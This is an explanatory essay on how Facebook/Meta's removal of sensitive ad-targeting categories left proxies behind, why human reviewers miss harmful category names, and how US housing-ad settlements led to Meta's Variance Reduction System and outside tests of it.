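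Graham Mudd, the Meta executive who announced the change, stressed that the options reflected people's interactions with content, not their personal attributes, according to ZDNet's *Facebook to remove some ad targeting functions by January*. Advertisers often ignored that distinction. A week after the removal began, The Markup's *Facebook Says It’s Dropped “Sensitive” Ad Targeting Categories* (2022) described ads for HIV therapies aimed at Germans with interests such as "homosexuality" and "World AIDS Day". One member of its panel had received versions of these ads more than 120 times in five months. ClinLife, a company that recruits patients for clinical trials, said it assumed that people Facebook had tagged as interested in a disease had that disease.

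The privacy group EPIC objected in *Facebook to Limit Ad Targeting for ‘Sensitive’ Characteristics* (2021) that the change didn't go far enough, because Facebook would keep using personal data to target ads and was giving up only some of the targeting options.

### How to measure a proxy

Whether the removal worked depends on how easily advertisers could reach the same people through other categories. The same question had arisen with race. Facebook renamed its "ethnic affinity" categories "multicultural affinity", then deleted them in 2020 after The Markup found a job ad that used one. For *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?*, The Markup's reporters searched ads that a paid panel of users had received between March and July 2021. Family Dollar, a discount chain, had aimed one at people interested in coupons, Black History Month and several Black fraternities and sororities.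 None of the ads they found appeared to break civil rights law, and a shop may have good reason to advertise to Black customers, but an advertiser with worse motives could use the same combination.

A name can suggest that a category is a proxy, but the better evidence is how much its audience overlaps with another's. Anyone with an advertising account can estimate this from the audience sizes in the ad tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a category for a television network has 10 million people and one for the network's awards show has 4 million. The advertiser asks for people who have either label, and the tool reports 10.4 million. The two categories add up to 14 million, so 3.6 million people must have both labels:

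10 million + 4 million − 10.4 million = 3.6 million

People with both labels make up 90% of the awards show's audience but only 36% of the network's, a difference that a single figure for overlap can hide. If Facebook removes the network category, an advertiser who switches to the awards show will waste little money, because nine in ten of the people he pays to reach also had the network label. But he will miss 64% of his former audience unless he finds more proxies.

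The method has other weaknesses. Small errors in the tool's estimates can change the result substantially. If the tool had reported 10.8 million instead of 10.4 million, the 90% figure would have fallen to 80%. The method also compares one label with another, and neither is the same as the trait. For example, many people who watch a Black television network aren't Black. Researchers can take the measurements only while both categories are still available.

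### What The Markup found still on the menu

Reporters at The Markup began their investigation in late October 2021, before the removal. They took potentially sensitive terms from their panel's data, then entered terms like these into Facebook's tools and recorded the suggestions. For instance, "African American culture" brought up "BET" (Black Entertainment Television) and *Essence* magazine. They used the estimated audience sizes to calculate how similar each term was to its suggestions. At the end of January 2022, they searched for all the terms again to see which were gone.

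The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) sets out the results, including these pairs:

| Removed | Still available | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| BET | BET Hip Hop Awards | 99% overlap in audiences |
| Fox News Channel | Judge Jeanine Pirro | 86% of the people interested in Pirro also had the Fox News label |
| Gay pride | RuPaul's Drag Race | more than 13 million users in common |
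| Diabetes mellitus awareness | Sugar substitute | a maker of insulin pens had used it |
| Autism Awareness | Epidemiology of autism | similar names |
| Tea Party Patriots | Tea party | similar names |

Pirro was a Fox News presenter. Going by the 86% figure, an advertiser who targeted her name would mostly reach Fox News followers, but the figure doesn't show what share of those followers the advertiser could reach. The Markup doesn't specify which of the two audiences the 99% for BET refers to, though it describes such options as reaching almost exactly the same users.

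The figure of 13 million for "RuPaul's Drag Race" is harder to interpret, because popular interests share many users by chance. If two unrelated interests each covered a tenth of 2 billion users, about 20 million people would have both. Better evidence that the programme worked as a proxy comes from an organisation that used it.

SMASH Labs recruits gay and bisexual men on Facebook for medical studies. Its consultant Daniel Carr told The Markup that after the removal it switched from terms like "LGBT culture" to "RuPaul's Drag Race", and that recruitment held steady. He thought the change had only made the work more complicated and let Facebook claim not to allow such targeting.

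Meta seems to have missed some categories through carelessness. Anyone who searched the menu for "autism" would have found "Epidemiology of autism". "Sugar substitute" is harder to judge, because dieters also use sweeteners and The Markup gives no overlap figure for it. Medtronic, which makes insulin pens, evidently thought the category was a good way to find diabetics, but stopped using it. Facebook promoted its own groups to people interested in *Vibe*, a magazine that The Markup considers a stand-in for the removed Black categories.

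The reporters sent Facebook several examples, including "telenovela", "BET Hip Hop Awards", "RuPaul's Drag Race" and Pirro. Facebook removed them without announcing it. A spokesman said removing sensitive options was "an ongoing process", but the company declined to explain how it decided what was sensitive. Facebook's tool had suggested the Hip Hop Awards to people looking at BET, so the two would have been easy to find.

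### Who lost by the removals

Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told The Markup that everyone in the field knew that removing terms was "not a complete solution", and that Facebook could do better if it wanted to. Till Speicher, who had studied discrimination in ad targeting, had similarly argued a year earlier that there are so many ways to target an ad that a determined advertiser will find one.

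Climate campaigners and medical researchers complained that the removals had cut them off from people they needed to reach. Mudd had acknowledged in the announcement that some organisations might suffer. SMASH Labs was affected twice, because Facebook also deleted its substitute category after The Markup asked about it. Every further removal would make it harder for some advertisers to reach a relevant audience. For example, if Meta removed the category for people who like telenovelas, a broadcaster could no longer use it to advertise a new one.

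These complaints are consistent with Korolova's view. Carr's experience supports it, because his group still found gay and bisexual men without the terms that named them. Someone who wanted to harass those men could have done the same. Organisations that lost reach may not have found a good proxy, or may have lacked the time and money to look for one. Piecemeal removal therefore tends to favour the advertisers willing to put in the most effort, who may well be the ones it was meant to stop.

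Removing an explicit label still gives users some protection even if a proxy remains, and how much depends on the harm. An employer who wants to avoid Black applicants needs only a rough match, so a proxy will do. A government looking for gay people can also use a proxy, but a click on an ad aimed at fans of a television programme is much weaker evidence against a person than a click on an ad aimed at "Homosexuality".

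After Meta removed the political categories, political advertisers targeted people by consumer habits and interests. Axios' *Targeting two Americas* (2022) analysed more than 93,000 targeting choices that 25 American campaigns and political groups had made since July 2022, and shows that Democrats and Republicans could still reach very different audiences. It doesn't prove that campaigns switched to these interests because of the removal, since they could use them before it too.

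### Larger interests in 2026

Meta's recent merging of interests into larger groups can weaken a proxy without banning it. Suppose Meta put the imaginary awards show's 4 million people into a music group of 20 million, and 20% of the other 16 million had the network label. The group would contain 6.8 million people with that label (3.6 million from the awards show and 3.2 million from the rest), or 34% of the total, compared with 90% for the awards show alone. An advertiser trying to reach people with the label would now spend about two-thirds of the budget on people without it.

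The awards show would have the same difficulty finding its own fans. An advertiser who wants the old precision can require people to belong to two or three of the larger groups at once, which may raise the share again.

The British campaign group Open Rights Group makes a related complaint about Meta in *Profiling by Proxy* (2025). It argues that proxies for sensitive traits come from combining many sources of data into one profile, so they can arise even when neither the platform nor the advertiser has a direct record of the trait.

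## Why approval by a person misses harmful categories

Merging interests gives Meta's reviewers fewer names to read, but they still have to recognise the harmful ones. In 2018 somebody at Facebook approved the category "white genocide conspiracy theory", although the problem was obvious from the name. Outsiders can't establish what went wrong in a particular approval, because Meta doesn't disclose the details of category review.

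There are eight plausible reasons why reviewers miss harmful categories. Facebook's statements directly support two: it promised human review only for new categories, and it split the checking of categories and ads between two teams. The other six are inferences from the cases and from research on people who check other kinds of machine output. They are the length of the category list, the rarity of harmful names, reviewers' lack of knowledge, their trust in the software, the practice of judging one label at a time, and revenue.

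### One good reviewer and 100,000 categories

Even a careful reviewer will leave harmful categories on sale if the list is long enough. As an invented example, suppose a platform has 100,000 categories, 500 of them harmful, and its reviewer catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. She rejects 475 harmful categories and 1,990 harmless ones, so only 19% of her rejections are correct. She also approves the other 25 harmful categories, any one of which is enough for a newspaper story.

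The reviewer's decisions are right 98% of the time. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time, because only 0.5% of the categories are harmful. A manager who compared the two by accuracy, or by how many advertisers complained about missing categories, would prefer the colleague.

At one minute per name, reading the whole list takes 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. At ten minutes, enough time to look up an unfamiliar name, it takes 16,667 hours, or just over eight years. If reviewers cost $50 an hour (also an invented figure), the slower check costs about $833,000. Facebook's advertising revenue in 2018 was $55 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the company took in that much about every eight minutes. Its real list was more than twice as long, but the cost would still have been trivial. The number of names therefore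 can't explain why Facebook didn't employ more reviewers, though it may explain why a reviewer hurried.

### Why people miss rare things

The invented reviewer's 95% catch rate is probably too high, because people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the participants missed 7% of the targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. With a 30% miss rate, the invented reviewer would leave 150 harmful categories on sale instead of 25.

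Experience doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Cancers in breast screening are also about as rare as harmful categories in the invented list. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and the list has five harmful categories per 1,000.

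Searching an X-ray image is still quite different from reading a label. A weapon can be hidden behind a hairdryer, and the searcher may give up before looking there, while a reviewer can read a category's whole name at a glance. But some misses happen because people who keep answering "nothing here" can start to give that answer too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes. Someone who has just approved 199 harmless categories could easily approve the 200th too quickly. The effect on labels is therefore probably real but smaller than in Wolfe's experiment.

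Facebook said in 2017 that only a small percentage of people had entered offensive terms in their profiles, so harmful category names were rare there too. This rarity may have made its reviewers careless, but that is an inference.

### Names the reviewer doesn't recognise

A reviewer who doesn't know what a name refers to won't recognize a harmful category by paying closer attention. If she sees little more than the name and an audience size, as Meta's developer pages suggest, "Skrewdriver" looks harmless. Usually someone else does know what the name refers to. The Los Angeles Times notes that the Southern Poverty Law Center had described National Socialist black metal as a white supremacist recruiting tool nearly 20 years before a musician found it in Facebook's ad tool.

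Harmful categories are harder to recognize when reviewers don't know the audience's language or region. Most of the audience for "white genocide conspiracy theory" was in Africa and Asia, so a reviewer who knew only American politics would have poorly understood what the phrase meant to many people in the category. Facebook hasn't disclosed which languages its category reviewers read.

An experiment with company pollution figures suggests that people miss more errors when spotting them takes specialist knowledge. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as one digit mistaken for another, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or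 type of emission. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, although every screen had a summary of the rules at the bottom.

The gap between 82% and 31% probably carries over to labels, even though many category decisions, unlike the emissions figures, have no correct answer. "Hitler" is like the spelling error, which almost anyone would notice, and "Skrewdriver" is like the error that only someone who understood the rules would catch.

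Missing knowledge also limits how much a second reviewer helps. Suppose the platform sells a category only if two equally good reviewers approve it. If their errors are independent, the second catches 95% of the first's 25 misses, and about one harmful category goes on sale. But suppose 20 of those misses are names like Skrewdriver that the second reviewer doesn't know either, and only five are slips. The second reviewer then catches the five slips, but the other 20 categories still go on sale.

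| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Harmful categories on sale | Harmless categories rejected | Hours at 1 minute | Hours at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25 | 1,990 | 1,667 | 16,667 |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | about 1 | about 3,940 | 3,333 | 33,333 |
| Two reviewers who don't know the same 20 names | about 20 | about 3,940 | 3,333 | 33,333 |

In both cases, adding a second reviewer doubles the hours of review and nearly doubles the number of harmless categories rejected. How much safety this adds depends on what the second reviewer knows that the first doesn't.

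### Trust in the software's proposal

A reviewer sees each category only after software has proposed it, and people tend to accept a machine's proposals and discount evidence against them. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments, found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

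Governments often rely on human checks despite this problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for such checks and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. In one of Green's examples, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

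The police comparison is imperfect because the officers and their software both had to determine whether two faces matched. Facebook's software estimated only whether users had engaged with a subject, and it was probably right that many people had engaged with the white genocide theory. The reviewer had to decide whether Facebook should sell access to those people, but may have confirmed that the topic was real without considering the sale.

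A task's design can also discourage objections. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues required half the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants objected less often, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy didn't suffer. In category review, the missed errors matter more, because approving a hate label does much more damage than wrongly rejecting a hobby. If Facebook's reviewers could approve with a click but had to justify a rejection, they had a reason to approve doubtful names.

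Half the participants in that experiment could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the bonus was so small. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. People who were sceptical of it caught more errors than people who liked it.

Reviewers may miss harmful categories even when they have time to investigate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people judge answers from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, after telling them that the model was usually right. In one of their two studies, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who researches a category for ten minutes may similarly find reasons to approve it if she was already inclined to.

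Other evidence, however, suggests that people can resist wrong advice from software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public on an identification task. Participants answered first, then received advice from an AI system. They followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time in one group and 9.0% in the other, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Answering first may have protected them, but a reviewer who sees the software's proposal from the start doesn't have that protection.

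Motivation and expertise probably matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was strongest among paid online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it, and much weaker among experts doing work close to their real job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

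Facebook's reviewers fall somewhere between these groups. They check categories as part of their job, but they may know no more about neo-Nazi music than an online worker does. It is reasonable to suspect that automation bias contributed to the 2018 approval, though nothing Facebook has disclosed confirms it.

### One label at a time, and only once

A reviewer can see some mistakes only by comparing labels. After the 2022 removals, The Markup (2022) found that "Hispanic culture" was gone but "Spanish language" remained, and "Social justice" was gone but "Social change" remained. Starbucks was still able to advertise a pistachio latte to people interested in "Contemporary R&B", "telenovela", "Spanish language" and "K-pop", which The Markup considers proxies for Black, Latino and Asian audiences.

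Keeping "Spanish language" is defensible because language schools need it. It is harder to think of a rule that would ban "Social justice" and allow "Social change". Most likely, staff either judged each name separately or searched for a list of words and removed the matches, but both explanations are guesses based on the results.

Facebook's 2017 promise of human review did not cover interests that advertisers could already choose, such as "pseudoscience", which is more direct evidence that the company concentrated on new categories. By February 2019 its spokesman was also describing an "ongoing review of our targeting options", according to the Los Angeles Times, so an approval was not always final. Yet advertisers could still target people interested in Goebbels. If the same staff see the same name on the same screen a second time, they will probably approve it again.

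### Two teams, and little to lose

Divided responsibility is the second cause with direct support. Facebook said in 2019 that the team checking the content of ads was separate from the one reviewing categories. The ad reviewers might assume that any category offered to advertisers has been approved, as they seem to have done in 2018, while the category reviewers might expect the ad reviewers to stop a recruiter's message.

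Green argues that policies requiring human oversight also shift blame for a faulty system from the managers who designed it to the front-line staff who operate it, while giving everyone else a false sense of security. He writes about government but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. Facebook called the 2018 approval a mistake, according to Gizmodo Australia. That description directs attention to one employee's decision, but managers decided how many names that employee had to read and what information came with them.

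Revenue, the most obvious motive for leaving harmful categories on sale, explains less than critics sometimes suggest. Facebook said that advertisers had seldom bought the Nazi categories, so deleting them would have cost it almost nothing. Profit better explains why the system as a whole is automated. The Los Angeles Times attributes Facebook's profit margins of more than 40% in 2018 to a high degree of automation, and a company with those margins has little reason to add people to a process that seems to run by itself. Dunn also mentions that advertisers had told Facebook how useful the profile terms were. Nobody had a comparable commercial reason to argue for deleting a harmful term.

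### Repairs that keep a person in the process

Requiring two of three reviewers to object before a category is rejected works much better in theory than letting either of two reviewers reject it. If the same invented reviewers make independent errors, about four harmful categories go on sale and the panel rejects only about 118 harmless ones, so roughly four in five rejections are right. This takes 5,000 hours at a minute per vote. Voting corrects slips caused by haste or by the rarity of harmful categories, but it doesn't help when most reviewers lack the same knowledge. It can even make the result worse, because two people who have never heard of Skrewdriver will outvote the one who has. A better rule would send a category for a longer look whenever anyone objects. The Madrid researchers used five votes per interest, but no platform appears to have publicly described doing this for targeting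 categories.

A platform can plant test items, names it already knows to be harmful, in the review queue and count how many its reviewers approve. Making one name in ten harmful on the invented list would require about 10,600 test items, which would add 176 hours of review at a minute each. Research gives limited reason to expect better detection from this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also raised false alarms. The breast-screening study found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen.

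Test items would still be worth using because they measure how much reviewers miss. They would also expose gaps in reviewers' knowledge. If most reviewers approved a neo-Nazi band, for example, the platform would learn that it needed someone who knew about music. But it could find only the gaps that someone there already knew how to test for. No company is publicly known to run such tests on category review.

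Approvals can go out of date, so a platform could review a category again when its audience grows sharply, when events make it more dangerous, or when an advertiser first tries to buy it. Reviewing categories at the first attempted purchase would also reduce the workload, because advertisers may never use much of the list. If they had bought only 20,000 of the hypothetical 100,000 categories, ten-minute checks of those 20,000 would take 3,333 hours. The main drawback would be a delay for the first buyer. Facebook has tried a loose version of repeat review, with its ongoing review in 2019 and the interests it paused during the pandemic, but it hasn't disclosed what prompts a second review.

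Platforms could assign categories to reviewers by language and subject, sending German names to people who read German and music to people who know extremist scenes. This would directly address reviewers' lack of knowledge. It might also reduce automation bias, since the evidence for that bias is weaker among experts. But specialists cost more per hour and are hard to find for small languages. The platform also has to know which names to send them, and it might send the band name "Skrewdriver" to someone who reviews hand tools. Facebook has promised more human review but hasn't said publicly that it assigns categories this way.

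A language model could read every name, explain unfamiliar ones and pass the most doubtful to a person. It would very likely recognise Skrewdriver, so it could add knowledge as well as speed. Suppose it flags 5,000 of the invented categories, including 475 of the 500 harmful ones. Nearly one in ten of the flagged names is then harmful, which reduces the rarity problem, and checking each for ten minutes takes 833 hours. If the reviewer catches 95% of the harmful names she sees, about 49 still go on sale, because the model didn't flag 25 and she missed 24. That is better than the 150 she would leave at the miss rate in Wolfe's experiment, but worse than the 25 if she read everything and kept up her 95%. It is safer to use the model as an extra check and have people continue to read the unflagged names.

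Relying on a model also brings back automation bias. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the model's, as the participants in the cadet study did. The model could also write the case for and against each category. In the other study by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, though it gave no overall advantage. Meta hasn't disclosed whether language models now sort categories for its reviewers.

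If platforms published a complete, searchable list of their ad-targeting categories, outsiders could look for harmful names without opening an advertising account and guessing one term at a time. Outsiders collectively know far more bands, slogans and languages than any review team. Facebook kept the options it removed in 2018 secret so that discriminatory advertisers wouldn't look for similar audiences, according to WordStream (2018), an advertising software company, but any advertiser can already search for the categories still offered.

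Publishing the list would cause the platform some embarrassment, and its staff would have to spend time answering complaints, many of them frivolous. Publication also works only if somebody has to act on the complaints, since "pseudoscience" remained available to advertisers for more than three years after ProPublica recorded it. Meta has never published its full list of interests in this form.

### Do the removals show that review worked?

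A defender of Facebook could reply that these cases give an unfair picture, because reporters find only the harmful categories that reviewers missed. Nobody outside the company sees the harmful suggestions that reviewers rejected before launch. The invented reviewer stopped 475 harmful categories, but newspapers would write only about the other 25. Facebook also removed more than 3 million terms in 2017, 5,000 options in 2018 and thousands more in 2022.

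The first part of this reply is right, and it is a good reason not to dismiss human review because of a few scandals. The removals are much weaker evidence that review works. In 2017 Facebook withdrew the profile terms wholesale. In 2018 it removed 5,000 options, mainly for excluding people, and Gizmodo Australia pointed out that these had got into the system in the first place. The categories removed in 2022 had mostly been acceptable under the earlier rules, so their removal reflects a change of policy more than the skill of reviewers.

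The Los Angeles Times's 2019 test makes a 95% catch rate hard to believe. At that rate, about one in 20 harmful names should still be available to advertisers. The newspaper reported at least five terms that it could target and four that returned no results. It chose what to test and probably reported its most striking finds, so these results aren't an estimate of the error rate. Facebook could have estimated that rate by having people who knew the subjects check a random sample of approved categories. Instead, it published the number of removals, which could be high because its reviewers were diligent or because the menu had contained so many harmful categories.

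## Housing ads in the United States and the measurement of who sees them

In the United States, a series of legal disputes over housing ads led the company to check the audience for the ads as well as the names of the targeting categories. The number of categories removed does not show who sees an ad.

### From one housing ad to a settlement

In 2016 ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing section and aimed it at people looking for a home. ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* describes how the reporters excluded anyone whom Facebook had assigned an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". The federal Fair Housing Act forbids housing ads that indicate a preference based on race, religion, disability or several other traits.

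Newspapers already had ways to catch discriminatory housing ads. At The New York Times, software flagged phrases such as "near churches" and people then reviewed those ads, according to *Facebook Is Letting Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, Pacific Standard's reprint of a ProPublica article. Checking the wording makes sense in print, where a landlord who wants only white tenants has to hint at it in the ad, but on Facebook he could keep the wording neutral and use the targeting to exclude everyone else.

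In November 2016 Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using ethnicity to target or hide housing, job and credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). The Benton Institute's *Facebook (Still) Letting Housing Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* reports that a year later ProPublica bought dozens of rental ads and hid them from groups that included African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad within minutes, according to FlowingData's *Facebook still allowed race exclusion for housing advertisers* (2017). The company had failed to enforce its promise about ethnicity, and the promise didn't cover proxies for disability, such as an interest in wheelchair ramps.

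The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and three local housing organisations sued Facebook in March 2018. They settled a year later, at the same time as groups and job seekers who had complained about employment ads. Facebook agreed to pay $5 million in total, according to Axios' *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads* (2019), and denied wrongdoing.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) binds the company only on housing ads, but a joint statement published by the ACLU (2019), the civil liberties organisation, describes a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads alike. The housing agreement set these limits:

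- Advertisers couldn't target by age, gender or zip code.
- Any area they chose around a town or address had to have a radius of at least 15 miles.
- Facebook had to withhold every category whose name described a protected group or appeared to be associated with one. Advertisers could use the remaining categories to include people but not to exclude them.
- The lookalike tool could no longer take account of age, gender, religious views or zip code, among other things.

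A circle with a 15-mile radius covers about 700 square miles, more than 500 times the area of the circle with a 0.63-mile radius that other advertisers can still choose. In a segregated city, the larger circle makes location a much weaker proxy for race.

The agreement also let the housing groups help review categories. Facebook had to show them new options before adding any to the housing menu, and they could create test ads to check whether the limits worked. But they had to cancel the test ads before any user saw them, and Facebook had to disclose only which tools were available, "not how those audience selection tools are used". The groups could confirm that a landlord was unable to explicitly exclude Black users, but they could not tell whether any Black users saw the ad.

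### Same audience, different viewers

The housing groups' checks did not cover ad delivery, which is Facebook's choice of which users see an ad. A few weeks after the settlement, researchers at Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the non-profit Upturn published evidence that this choice could produce audiences that differed greatly by race and gender, even when the advertiser had not targeted by either.

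For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They ran ads with different content at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers. Any difference in who saw them then had to come from how Facebook handled the content.

Facebook told advertisers the gender and region of the people reached, but not their race. The researchers inferred race using North Carolina's public voter records, which include it. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so a viewer's region indicated their probable race. About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen regions, and the researchers couldn't classify those viewers.

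The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five pictures, and several kinds of housing. Each ad linked to real listings. The table gives some of the results, with race measured only among Black and white users.

| Ad | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashiers | 85% women |
| Taxi drivers | 75% Black |
| Janitors | over 65% women, over 75% Black |
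| Luxury homes to rent | 27% white |
| Cheap houses to buy | 49% white |

The evidence of skew in the housing results is the 22-point gap between the two ads, not the distance of either from 50%. One housing ad's audience was 27% white, but a generic ad that only linked to Google had a similar audience, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the list used Facebook. The researchers also set their ads to attract clicks, so the results might differ for an advertiser who asked Facebook to show an ad to as many people as possible. They tested only their own ads, so the lumber result doesn't establish how Facebook delivers lumber ads in general.

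The researchers found two causes, one of which was price. When they raised the daily budget for the same ad from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% men to under 45%. They attribute this to other advertisers competing harder for women, which makes an ad with a small budget lose more of the auctions to reach them. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach fewer women without knowing it.

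The other cause was Facebook's prediction of who would find an ad relevant. To separate this prediction from users' actual reactions, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. In a test aimed at all American adults, the audience was about 60% men for ads with stereotypically masculine pictures and about 45% men for ads with stereotypically feminine ones. These shares were about the same whether or not people could see the pictures, so software must have classified the images and chosen viewers accordingly.

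Limits on categories weren't enough because they restrict only what the advertiser can choose, and the software then selects who sees the ad from the remaining audience. Ali and colleagues argue that the limits could make delivery matter more, because advertisers who can't narrow their audience leave more of the selection to Facebook. Their results with transparent pictures offer some support for this. The gap between masculine and feminine pictures was about four points among uploaded lists of a few hundred thousand users, compared with about 15 when Facebook could choose from the whole country.

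### How the Variance Reduction System works

The US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and in March 2019 formally charged the company over both ad targeting and ad delivery. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's ad delivery system contributed to discrimination. The case went to the Justice Department, which sued the company, by then called Meta, in June 2022 and settled the same day.

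Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, a trivial sum for a company of its size, and again admitted no wrongdoing. More importantly, it kept the 2019 limits on targeting and had to give the government 30 days to object to any new category for housing ads. It gave up the revised lookalike tool and had to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it and corrects the delivery if the two groups differ too much. Eggerton reports in *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight* that the Justice Department called this the first court oversight of Meta's ad targeting and delivery.

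The system starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights these people by how many ads they saw. Someone who saw 300 ads in the month counts ten times as much as someone who saw 30, because Meta had ten times as many chances to show the first person the housing ad. Meta works from a sample of about 6,000 people.

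Meta then takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and zip code, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. A surname common among Hispanic Americans raises the estimated probability that a person is Hispanic, and living in a mostly Hispanic area raises it further. Meta assigns each person to the most probable group, with a threshold of 50%. It uses only the totals for each group and adds random noise to them so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race.

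Once the ad is running, the system repeatedly calculates the variance. It takes the difference between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the times the ad was shown, adds up the differences without regard to sign, and halves the sum. Here is an invented example for race:

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of showings at first | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
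| Black | 20% | 32% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| White | 55% | 42% | 48% |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Before the correction, the differences are 12, 3, 13 and 2 points. The variance is half their sum, or 15%, so 15 of every 100 showings would have to go to people in a different group for the two distributions to match. After the correction, the differences are 6, 1, 7 and 0 points, and the variance is 7%.

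The system corrects this by changing bids. In Meta's auction, an ad's total value is the bid multiplied by the estimated action rate, plus a score for ad quality. Suppose the bid for a white user is $5, the estimated chance of a click is 2% and the quality score is 0.03. The total is 0.13, and the ad loses to a rival with 0.15. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.3, the total rises to 0.16 and the ad wins. It can also lower bids for people in a group that has seen too much of the ad. The software that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid doesn't receive the user's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, and learns from past data which adjustment is likely to help.

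Meta and the government agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%:

| Largest variance allowed | Ads shown at least 300 times | Ads shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

After its correction, the invented ad would count towards the 10% target for race but not the 5% target. The targets for race are looser throughout and allow up to 19% of the larger ads to exceed a 10% variance.

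Meta had to report every four months to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta paid and the government approved. If Meta missed the targets in two consecutive periods, the government could start a dispute that might end in court.

### What outsiders could check

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Guidehouse's check was limited to recalculating the variance from totals that Meta supplied and comparing the results with the targets. The firm ran no ads of its own and had no access to the underlying data, so it could catch a mistake in Meta's arithmetic but had little chance of noticing a wrong count. It also received no information about costs. In its published review, Guidehouse acknowledged that the 50% threshold for race could affect the results but accepted it as standard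 practice.

Imana and colleagues, a group that again included Korolova, tested the system from the outside. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once without the declaration. Real housing ads have to carry the declaration, so the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. They tested each of six ads for race and for gender on three audiences, which gave 36 pairs.

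The system met the settlement's requirements. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. The variance for gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without the system.

These results probably make the system look slightly more effective than it is. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the ads that had gone through the system, and any group of ads tends to be close to its own average. However, a separate check supports their estimate that 42% of the eligible audience was Black, since about 43% of the people whom Meta had matched to accounts were Black.

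With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach 1,000 people. These figures largely measure the same loss, because a fixed budget that reaches a tenth fewer people costs about 11% more per person. In four of the six tests with the hair product ad, which without the system went mostly to Black users and women, the audience became more balanced, but the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared.

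The researchers found this loss was avoidable. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. An ordinary advertiser can't do this because Meta doesn't offer race as a targeting option, but Meta could use the estimates it already makes to do it for them.

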